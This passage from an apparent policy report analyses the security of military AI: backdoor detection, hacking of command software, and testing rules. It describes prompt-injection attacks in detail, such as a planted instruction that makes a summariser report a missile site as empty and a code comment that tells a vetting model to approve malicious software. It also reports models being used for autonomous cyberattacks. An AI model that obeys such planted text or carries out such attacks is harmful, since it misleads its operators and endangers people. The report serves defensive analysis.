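| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
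| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network-traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These scores are good, but the perfect one is misleading because the language models in that round had triggers that worked over 95 per cent of the time. When the testers tried the four best detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. That trial involved only 12 models, and in an earlier round on question-answering models the typical drop was small. Still, an attacker who can display a trigger many times may accept a less reliable backdoor that is harder to find. The programme also largely left out models with more than 7 billion parameters.

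As with launchers, false alarms can outnumber correct detections if backdoored models are rare. Some of these false alarms point to real weaknesses, because models can learn false shortcuts without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural Trojans, and an enemy could exploit them too.

Investigators may not recognise a trigger even after it has been reconstructed. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify triggers from eight options. With one team's reconstructions, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish but only 5 per cent recognised wood grain, which is worse than guessing.

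A deployed system can also check each incoming picture for a trigger. A method called STRIP overlays the picture with others and compares the model's answers. The answers vary for an ordinary picture, but a trigger tends to force the same one every time. The model has to run repeatedly for each picture, which could be too slow for a small drone in its final approach.

### Retraining

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even if nobody has found the trigger. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong et al., 2020) reports that a few passes through a small clean dataset disabled backdoors in image classifiers without reducing the classifiers' normal performance. Souly and colleagues found that clean training gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor, but the speed depended on how they had planted it.

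An army that photographs and labels its own vehicles could retrain a purchased detector this way at modest cost. It would need to keep the retraining data away from the original suppliers, or the new data could reintroduce the poison. It would also have trouble confirming that the poison was gone, since the model had passed its ordinary tests before retraining too. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can check that a known trigger no longer works but cannot be certain that the model has no others.

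## How can targeting and command software be hacked, and what do language models add?

An enemy can break into targeting and command software with the same methods criminals use on office networks. If the software includes a language model, the enemy can also hide instructions in text that the model reads. This attack, called prompt injection, may not require breaking in.

### Ordinary intrusion

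An intruder usually gets in with a stolen login or through a fault in outdated software. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the fault, which makes every computer still running the old version an easier target.

Even simple mistakes can expose military data. In July 2018 the security company Recorded Future reported that a hacker had got in through a router that still had its factory password and taken documents about the Reaper drone from an Air Force captain's computer. The files later leaked onto the dark web, according to ITPro's *US military weapons systems found to have vulnerabilities*.

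Nobody can rule out stolen logins in a system with many users. Suppose an enemy has a probability *p* of stealing any given login in a year, and the thefts are independent. With *N* accounts, its chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If the enemy has a 1 in 10,000 chance (*p*) of getting a given user's login in a year, and there are 100,000 users (*N*), roughly the number Maven had in September 2026, it can expect to get ten logins a year. Its chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000.

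Designers therefore assume that an attacker will get in, and they try to limit what each account can do. If each account can open only 1 per cent of the records, ten stolen logins expose at most 10 per cent of them, whereas a single login would expose everything if accounts had no limits. In the Pentagon's version, called Zero Trust, the system checks a user's identity and permission at every request, even one from inside the network.

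### What testers found in US weapons

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published its first broad review of weapon cybersecurity in October 2018. It reported that between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found serious faults in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested. One team of two people got into a system within an hour and controlled it fully within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One programme office had corrected only 1 of the 20 faults found in an earlier test. Some programme officials dismissed test results as unrealistic.

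The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic testing for the Pentagon and reports to Congress. Its teams ran 49 cyber assessments in fiscal 2022. DOT&E reported in *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* that even partial Zero Trust measures could help if well-trained defenders operated them. The following year, fairly simple cyberattacks delivered by radio caused critical disruptions to missions, DOT&E reported. Radio could give an attacker a way into a system with no internet connection.

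In the year to September 2025, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive an enemy's attacks, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Six could, two could in part and four could not, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, 30 per cent of systems had passed. The 2025 rate is higher, but the difference could be due to chance. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight.

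The same office supported more than 70 cyber assessments that year, many of them during military exercises. It concluded that moving to cloud computing lets forces share data as never before but also concentrates the cyber risks of several missions on the same infrastructure. Maven is an example of both effects. Nine teams also tried to enter secure buildings in person, and at several sites they found weaknesses that would have let an intruder attack the networks inside.

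DOT&E also reported that its red teams, the groups authorised to attack as an enemy would, were finding it harder to get in and stay in. Defences may have improved, but the office added that the teams need more resources, so a lack of resources could be part of the explanation. In some tests of individual systems, certain networks or subsystems were off limits, so a system can pass without anyone having attacked the part an enemy would choose.

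The assessments the office listed total 72 events and campaigns, and apparently only one concerned AI. The office spent much of its AI effort that year developing methods, through working groups and an event that set AI-enabled attackers against AI-enabled defenders.

Commanders may not know what the test results mean for them. According to Breaking Defense, David McKeown, then a senior Pentagon cybersecurity official, said in 2025 that the department analyses weapons and publishes the results, but that he didn't think the combatant commands understood the effect on their missions. Test data is also limited for some systems. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the software that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations could withstand a cyberattack.

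### The Army's command prototype

The most detailed public case concerns Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a US Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril boasted that the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

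On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, sent an internal memo about its security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which draws on Reuters, reports the memo's main findings. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity faults in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible faults still to be assessed.

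None of these faults involved a trained model, and each made the others more dangerous. An intruder with a supply clerk's login could have read an artillery unit's plans, and the Army would have had no log of it. Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the system as very high risk because of the likelihood of an enemy gaining "persistent undetectable access."

Chiulli blamed haste as well as the code, saying there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

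The Army and the companies responded when the memo became public that October. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot and said the concerns had already been dealt with in normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's superior, the Army's chief information officer Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks. Collins (2025) reports that the Army and the developer had resolved the problems.

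Quick repairs are plausible, because adding logs and access limits is much easier in a young prototype than in a finished system. But all these assurances came from organisations responsible for the prototype, and none cited an independent retest. Palantir's answer also addressed only part of the criticism, which covered the whole platform and the applications on it.

In August 2026, the Army's NGC2 platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the platform, and that scanning continues during use. Army Cyber Command had also tested the platform's defences over the previous year. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically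 isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not give the outcome.

That incident is evidence that the monitoring can react to a misbehaving program. It is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch an intruder who signs in with a real soldier's account and does what that soldier normally does. Security also has to suit the people using it. An earlier version made troops repeatedly type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, which encourages people to bypass the rule. Commanders got the vendors to replace this with a single login and further checks in the background.

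The Army is meanwhile fielding NGC2 more widely. In June 2026 it chose Anduril, again with Palantir, to provide the shared data layer, its first major award beyond the prototype, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. In September III Armored Corps became the first unit to exchange an older network for NGC2 under a new fielding process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, MeriTalk's *GAO* reports, and a fault in the shared data layer would then affect all of them.

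### Language models in Maven and GenAI.mil

Claude, Anthropic's language model, reached classified US networks through a partnership with Palantir that the companies announced in November 2024. In March 2026 the Washington Post, citing unnamed people, reported that Maven, working with Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets in the war with Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven also contains other algorithms, so this account does not establish how much of the ranking Claude did.

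By then Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon because the company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. OpenAI and xAI agreed that month to supply their models for classified networks, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

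Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them, but it also complicates security. Each model responds differently to a malicious document, so test results for one are a poor guide to how its replacement will respond. An enemy can also practise on the public version of a commercial model before trying to deceive the classified one.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, reaches far more people. Stanley testified in May 2026 that it had over 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 agents. An agent is a language model that can carry out a task in several steps by using tools, for example to search files or send messages. His examples were modest, such as searching the US legal code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict. He did not say how many of the agents people used regularly, or which could change records.

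More than 30,000 people had received the platform's training, about one for every 40 users. Some of the other users may have learned elsewhere how to use the models safely. Stanley said the agents improve security, but he didn't mention prompt injection in his written statement.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next token from everything it has received so far:

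*P*(next token | developer's instructions, user's request, document).

The model receives all three parts as a single sequence, with special markers showing where each part begins. Developers train the model to follow the instructions and treat the document only as information. But the model learns this behavior from examples, and the software doesn't enforce it. If a sentence in the document looks enough like an instruction, the model may follow it.

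Ordinary software can avoid this problem. A website that looks up a customer's name can send the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Programmers used to mix the two, which allowed a common attack called SQL injection. Separating them largely solved the problem. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that language models have no equivalent separation and that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

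The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation. Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in web pages and other content that a model would later retrieve, a method they called indirect prompt injection (*Not What You've Signed Up For*, 2023). In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a serious vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Anyone could email an employee hidden instructions, and when the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could leak internal data to the sender without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the fault and said it had affected no customers.

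The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that such a leak requires all of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. A military network with no internet connection removes the easiest way to send data out, which makes the theft of secrets less likely. But an injected sentence could still change what the model tells its own users.

### From a planted sentence to a target list

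Suppose an army intercepts 200 messages about a region, and a language model summarises them for a targeting cell. The enemy expected the interception and included a sentence in one message instructing the model to report that a certain missile site is probably empty and to leave out anything that suggests otherwise. A person who read the message would find the sentence strange, but nobody has time to read all 200. If the model follows this instruction, the summary will describe the site as probably empty.

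Another program then uses the summary to update its estimate that a launcher is still at the site. Maven's ranking method isn't public, but a simple system might use

score = military value × probability that the target is there.

| Site | Value | Probability before | Score before | Probability after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the launcher | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
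| B, a fuel depot | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

Site B moves to the top of the list. If the commander has only one aircraft, it bombs the depot and the launcher survives. The ranking formula worked as designed, so an investigator who checked only that step would find nothing wrong. An enemy could also try to raise a site's score to make the army waste a missile or hit civilians.

Armies planted false documents long before language models existed, and a well-made one can fool an analyst. But an ordinary false report is weighed against the other 199 messages, whereas an injected instruction can change how the model treats all of them. The enemy can also hide the instruction from human readers, for instance by putting it in white text on a white page.

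No one has publicly documented such an attack on a military system. It would work only if the enemy's text reached a model, the model followed the instructions in it, and everyone who saw the result missed the error. Intelligence collection makes the first condition easy to meet. Stanley told Congress that Maven's teams had added new sources of signals intelligence during the Iran campaign and had met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. If language models read such feeds, a day leaves little time to check what an outsider could put in them.

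### How often injections succeed

Published success rates for attacks range from almost zero to well over half, depending on the model, the task and the number of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian and colleagues, describes the largest independent test of 2026, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. Every model failed at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

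Even a 0.5 per cent success rate is high if the enemy can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 planted messages would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice they are not independent, because some tasks resist every attempt and others fail quickly. On another, harder test, Anthropic found that a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

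How often attacks succeed depends on the task as much as on the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety document published in February 2026, reports that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding test, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without added safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Models released since then may do better, but a military buyer would still need the rate for its own task rather than a single figure for the model.

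None of these tests resembles a targeting cell. The competitors could see at once whether an attack had worked and adjust it. An enemy who plants a message may never find out, so the laboratory rates are too high for a closed military system. But the competitors were volunteers, and a state could spend months preparing a single message for an important day.

### What the defences achieve

The most useful comparison of defences comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024), a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads emails, files and web pages that may contain injections. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

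| Defence | Injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 69% |
| Marking where outside text begins and ends | 42% | 73% |
| Repeating the user's request after the text | 28% | 86% |
| A detector that screens text for injections | 8% | 41% |
| Allowing only the tools the task needs | 7% | 73% |

Limiting the agent's permissions worked best and did not reduce its ordinary performance. If the user asks for a summary, then before the agent reads anything it loses the ability to send messages, so an instruction to send one has no effect. The method fails when the attack needs only the tools the task requires. The detector stopped almost as many attacks but also blocked so much harmless text that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

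However, these were fixed attacks, and an enemy would adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks to defeat each of 12 published defences against injections and related attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Defences for image classifiers had failed against adaptive attacks in the same way.

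Separating data from instructions offers firmer protection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, while the other reads outside text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and refuses actions that would break the security rules. Text in a document therefore can't add a step to the plan. The system completed 77 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

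But the guarantee covers the system's actions but not the content of its answers. If the user asks for a summary, the second model must still read the enemy's message, and an injection in that message can corrupt the summary, as in the missile site example. A partial remedy is to summarise each message separately, so that one message cannot affect how the model treats the rest, and then combine the results with ordinary software. Each claim in the final summary should also link to its source passage. An enemy could still lie in its own message, but it could no longer suppress the other 199 messages.

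The Pentagon and its suppliers emphasise human approval more than any other defence. It works well when the person can see what is wrong, for example when an agent that should be summarising reports asks to delete them. It works less well against a false summary, because an approver who sees only the summary has nothing to compare it with. People also tire of approving requests, and approval can easily become automatic. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests, though most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how many attacks people missed. An approver would probably catch more false summaries by checking a few against the original messages than by approving all of them without seeing the originals.

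### AI as the attacker

Language models can also find and exploit the ordinary faults described at the start of this section. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including government agencies. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few key decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

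The UK AI Security Institute tests how far models can carry out a cyberattack without human help. One of its exercises, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, became the first to finish. It completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the exercise soon afterwards.

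If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can run all ten at the same time. The main limit on attacks is then computing power instead of the time of scarce experts. A country with few skilled hackers could attack many more networks than before, and a country with many could leave the routine steps to the model.

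The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run military one because no defenders responded to the intrusion and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a monitored network, ten simultaneous attempts would produce ten times as much detectable activity. The institute's result therefore applies most directly to poorly monitored systems, such as the early NGC2 prototype, which kept no logs. DOT&E's observation that red teams were finding it harder to get in also calls for caution, because it describes the year before these models appeared.

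Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that he was concerned about "cyber weapons" such as Mythos, according to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. An executive order that week set up a clearinghouse in which AI companies take part in cybersecurity work. Defenders can use the same models to search their own code, and have the advantage of being able to read all of it. But they have to repair the faults they find on every fielded computer, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired fault. Making faults easier to find therefore helps the defender only if repairs also become faster. Defenders can have many faults to repair, as with the three NGC2 applications that each had more than 200 possible faults.

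The Army intends to use AI for part of this work. Its Project Gatekeeper will vet vendors' code in an isolated environment before the code enters the Army's network, and is meant to speed up the approval of new software, according to *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026). If the vetting relies on a language model, a malicious supplier could hide an instruction in the code's comments telling the model to approve the program. The isolated environment would keep bad code off the network during the check, but it would not stop the model from wrongly approving that code. The Army would need to confirm the model's verdict by other means, such as conventional scanners that do not follow instructions in the text they examine.

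## What testing is required before fielding, and what can it prove?

The Pentagon requires two kinds of testing for autonomous weapons. Developmental testing looks for faults and checks a system against its specification. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use it in combat. Both can show that failures are rare under the conditions tested, but they cannot guarantee that failures will stay rare when an enemy chooses the conditions.

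### Who tests what

The specification for the detector that searches drone video for missile launchers might require it to find 90 per cent of launchers from 3 kilometres away in clear weather. In developmental testing, the contractor and the Pentagon office buying the system fly the drone over parked launchers and count how many the detector finds. In operational testing, a typical crew uses the whole system against troops playing the enemy, perhaps at night, under jamming, with launchers hidden among farm lorries. A detector can meet its specification and still fail this test, for instance because it raises alarms faster than the crew can check them.

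The Pentagon's research and engineering office oversees developmental testing. In 2025 it published guidebooks on such testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but programme managers do not have to follow them. The armed services have their own agencies for operational testing, separate from the offices that buy weapons. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, approves the test plans of the largest programmes and of any others it chooses to oversee.

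Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after critics complained that the services were evaluating their own weapons. Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code protects its independence. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports directly to the defense secretary and sends Congress an annual report. The director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff sharply in 2025, but it keeps these duties.

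Section 4171 bars a major programme from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational test. An assessment based only on simulation or documents does not count. The contractor's staff may not take part unless they would also support the system in combat. Section 4172 adds live-fire testing, in which testers typically attack a system with the weapons it would face in war.

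These laws limit production but not use, so a service can give troops the first few units before the test is over. Limiting production effectively slows a tank programme, but it does much less to slow the spread of software, which anyone with access can copy in seconds.

Congress may also change who does the testing. A Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a command for robotic systems with its own budget and authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The services already run their own operational tests, so there is precedent, but a command set up to field drones quickly would have a strong interest in seeing them pass. As of October 2026, only the Senate's version of the bill contained the provision.

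### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest published version (Department of Defense, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Kolibri drone would be semi-autonomous by this definition, because its pilot marks the target before the drone locks on.

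Both kinds of weapon must go through developmental and operational testing, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." The directive's definition of failure includes those caused by jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and supply-chain tampering, so it covers nearly every attack described so far. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data, as Ukraine has to do whenever Russia repaints its trucks. Changes made after the initial operational test require more testing to confirm that critical safety features still work.

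The directive sets no numerical standard for these requirements. It requires "sufficient confidence" and a reduction of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and officials decide what those phrases mean for each weapon.

Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. In this second review, they must verify, among other things, that testing covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that someone will monitor the weapon in use. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review.

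The review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, to some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects, or to non-lethal systems that use no physical force and act only against equipment. The deputy defense secretary can also waive it in cases of urgent military need. The separate duty to test still applies after a waiver, but the senior officials who would have checked the testing no longer do so before the weapon reaches troops. Under a law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days of any waiver, explain the reasons and state how long it will last.

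The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber tools or systems that are not weapons. The Maven Smart System proposes targets but does not fire weapons, so it probably falls outside the directive even when its output leads directly to a strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

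The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put US troops and allies at risk, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if it shortened testing. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the existing definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

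The memorandum leaves unclear whether testing will become weaker. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Some of those methods may be classified, in which case outsiders could not judge them.

### How far programmes follow the rules

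Requirements also need people to carry them out. The directive takes its definition of "robust AI" from a separate plan for responsible AI. The GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division that manages this work had filled 3 of its 10 posts.

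KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO also surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The answers do not prove that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because not all the projects were weapons. But the three officials who did not know about monitoring had probably not planned for it.

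### Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, gives much more detail on testing AI. It covers AI-enabled command software as well as weapons. Its most useful rule is that testers must keep an independent set of test pictures that developers never receive, in addition to the set they share. The independent set must have no pictures in common with the other sets, must represent real operations, and must include conditions missing from the training data.

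A developer can get a misleading score on a shared test without cheating. Suppose it tries 50 versions of a detector on the same 1,000 pictures, and the true accuracy of every version is 90 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 92 per cent by luck. The developer chooses that version and reports its score, but on new pictures it will be right only about 90 per cent of the time.

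The manual also requires live-fire testing of an AI-enabled system to include data poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information from the model. Test organisations are supposed to get access to the training data and the model's parameters through the contract, which would let them make white-box attacks. However, the manual sets no minimum number or strength for the attacks, so a programme outside DOT&E's oversight could try one weak attack and claim to have complied.

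Testers must then evaluate the model inside the complete system. This includes testing it after it has been compressed to run on a smaller computer, which may reveal backdoors that were inactive before compression. Testers also examine whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and react in time. A detector that makes few mistakes may still be dangerous if its users never notice them.

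The biggest gap in the manual is that it excludes generative AI, which includes language models. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, for example by flying a simulated jet thousands of times. The Department of Defense said it had focused on more mature methods and would update the manual once it had suitable procedures for the rest, but it does not appear to have done so. The Pentagon's general rules for operational testing still apply to language models, but the special procedures for AI do not. The manual therefore covers a Maven detector that labels launchers but not a language model that summarises reports about the same launchers.

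Britain's Ministry of Defence had published its own rules a month earlier, in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936). They apply across all of defence and cover more kinds of AI than the American rules, including generative models. They also put more weight on named senior officers, who are responsible for AI risks in their part of the organisation, and adjust the required evidence to the level of risk. But Britain has no counterpart to DOT&E with a legal duty to report test results to the legislature, so outsiders are less likely than in the United States to learn that a test went badly.

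### What a clean record proves

Testers can calculate how much a series of successful trials proves. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* trials in a row succeed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The usual standard is 95 per cent confidence. To find the number of trials it requires, testers set this probability to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

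For a failure rate of 1 per cent, *n* is 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. For 0.1 per cent, it is 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995. *n* is close to 3/*p*, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ukraine's trial of AI-guided drones gave each maker three attempts. Even a maker whose drone hit the target every time showed only that the drone fails less than 63 per cent of the time.

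The confidence figure means that a system with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would get through 299 trials without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time. A system that passes does not necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what share of the systems tested are bad.

Good systems can also fail this test. A weapon that fails 0.5 per cent of the time meets a limit of 1 per cent, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. It would need a true failure rate of about 0.017 per cent to pass 95 per cent of the time. Testers can allow one failure, but then they need 473 trials for the same confidence. A programme manager with a decent weapon and a fixed budget therefore has a reason to prefer a short test with a vague standard.

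Updates multiply the work. If engineers retrain a model every month and testers repeat the shorter series for each version, they need

12 × 299 = 3,588 trials a year.

For the 0.1 per cent limit, testers would need 35,940 trials. Each new version also adds another chance of wrongly passing a system. If all twelve versions really failed 1 per cent of the time, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one would pass the test for the 1 per cent limit. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 6,500 trials over the year. Testers can avoid some of these trials by reusing evidence from earlier versions, but only if they can show that the update did not change the tested behaviour.

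These numbers are manageable when testing a model by itself, since a computer can run a detector on 3,000 stored pictures in minutes, but they are impractical for live missile shots. The largest tests are therefore usually the least realistic, and an operational test may consist of a few dozen flights.

Trials must also be independent, but video frames from the same flight are not, because they share the same weather, terrain and target. Suppose testers take 100 frames from each of 30 flights, for a total of 3,000. If the correlation between errors within a flight is 0.5, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The 3,000 frames are then equivalent to about 59 independent trials, and a perfect score supports a claim that the failure rate is below roughly 5 per cent, rather than 0.1 per cent.

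### Why the bound fails against an enemy

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which troops will use the system. An enemy will instead look for the conditions most likely to cause a failure.

Suppose an enemy finds a netting pattern that hides a launcher from the detector 90 per cent of the time, and puts it on a fifth of its launchers. If *p* is the failure rate in ordinary conditions, *a* the failure rate under attack and *q* the share of targets that use the trick, the overall failure rate is

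(1 − *q*) · *p* + *q* · *a*.

With *p* at 1 per cent, the failure rate is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 18.8 per cent. The test result was valid, but the detector now fails nearly nineteen times as often as the test allowed. If the enemy puts the netting on every launcher, the rate rises to 90 per cent. More ordinary trials would not have helped, because they give a more precise estimate of *p* but no information about *a*.

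Testers can estimate *a* by attacking the system themselves, as the manual requires. A successful attack proves that the weakness exists, but if all their attacks fail, the enemy may still find one that works, as researchers did against most of the published defences described earlier.

A model's success in the field also makes old tests less relevant, because it gives the enemy a reason to change its camouflage. Reprogramming the model quickly helps, but each new version needs testing.

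### Other limits

Testers of conventional software can read its code, find a rule such as "reject speeds above 900 km/h", and test values just below and above the limit. A neural network contains millions of numbers and no such rule, so testers don't know where its behaviour will change. They also can't test every combination of conditions. Ten conditions, such as season, light and altitude, with four settings each give 1,048,576 combinations. The manual recommends choosing tests that include every pair of settings at least once. This takes only a few dozen tests, but they will probably miss a fault that occurs only when four particular settings combine.

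Retraining can also damage a model's existing abilities. Teaching a detector to recognise striped trucks changes parameters it also uses for plain ones, so it may get worse at recognising those. Training usually involves some randomness, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. Testers therefore have to examine the exact version that will go to the troops, even if another version trained on the same data has passed.

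Data on enemy equipment is scarce because enemies hide their newest weapons. If an army has 40 usable pictures of a new launcher, developers and testers have to divide them, because a picture used for training can't be used for testing. Even if the testers kept all 40 and the detector made no mistakes, they could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 7 per cent of such launchers. The manual allows artificial pictures, which are easy to produce in any number. The result then depends on whether the simulation shows the launcher as a real camera would, and checking that requires real pictures.

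Programs that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. Suppose a system runs each picture through four programs that each fail 1 per cent of the time. The whole system should fail at most 4 per cent of the time, but only if testers measured each program on the inputs it will get from the others. A tracking program may work perfectly when a detector draws one box around each vehicle. But if the detector reports one vehicle as two, as in RAND's Jeep trial, the tracker might follow a vehicle that doesn't exist.

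The people using the system are equally hard to test. A crew that knows testers are watching will probably check each alarm carefully and may catch most of the model's mistakes, but it might check far fewer alarms after three nights without sleep, when the detector has been right all week. An operational test can reproduce some of this strain, but one lasting a few days can't show how much soldiers will trust a system after using it for months.

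## What has happened when automated systems met conditions they had not been tested for?

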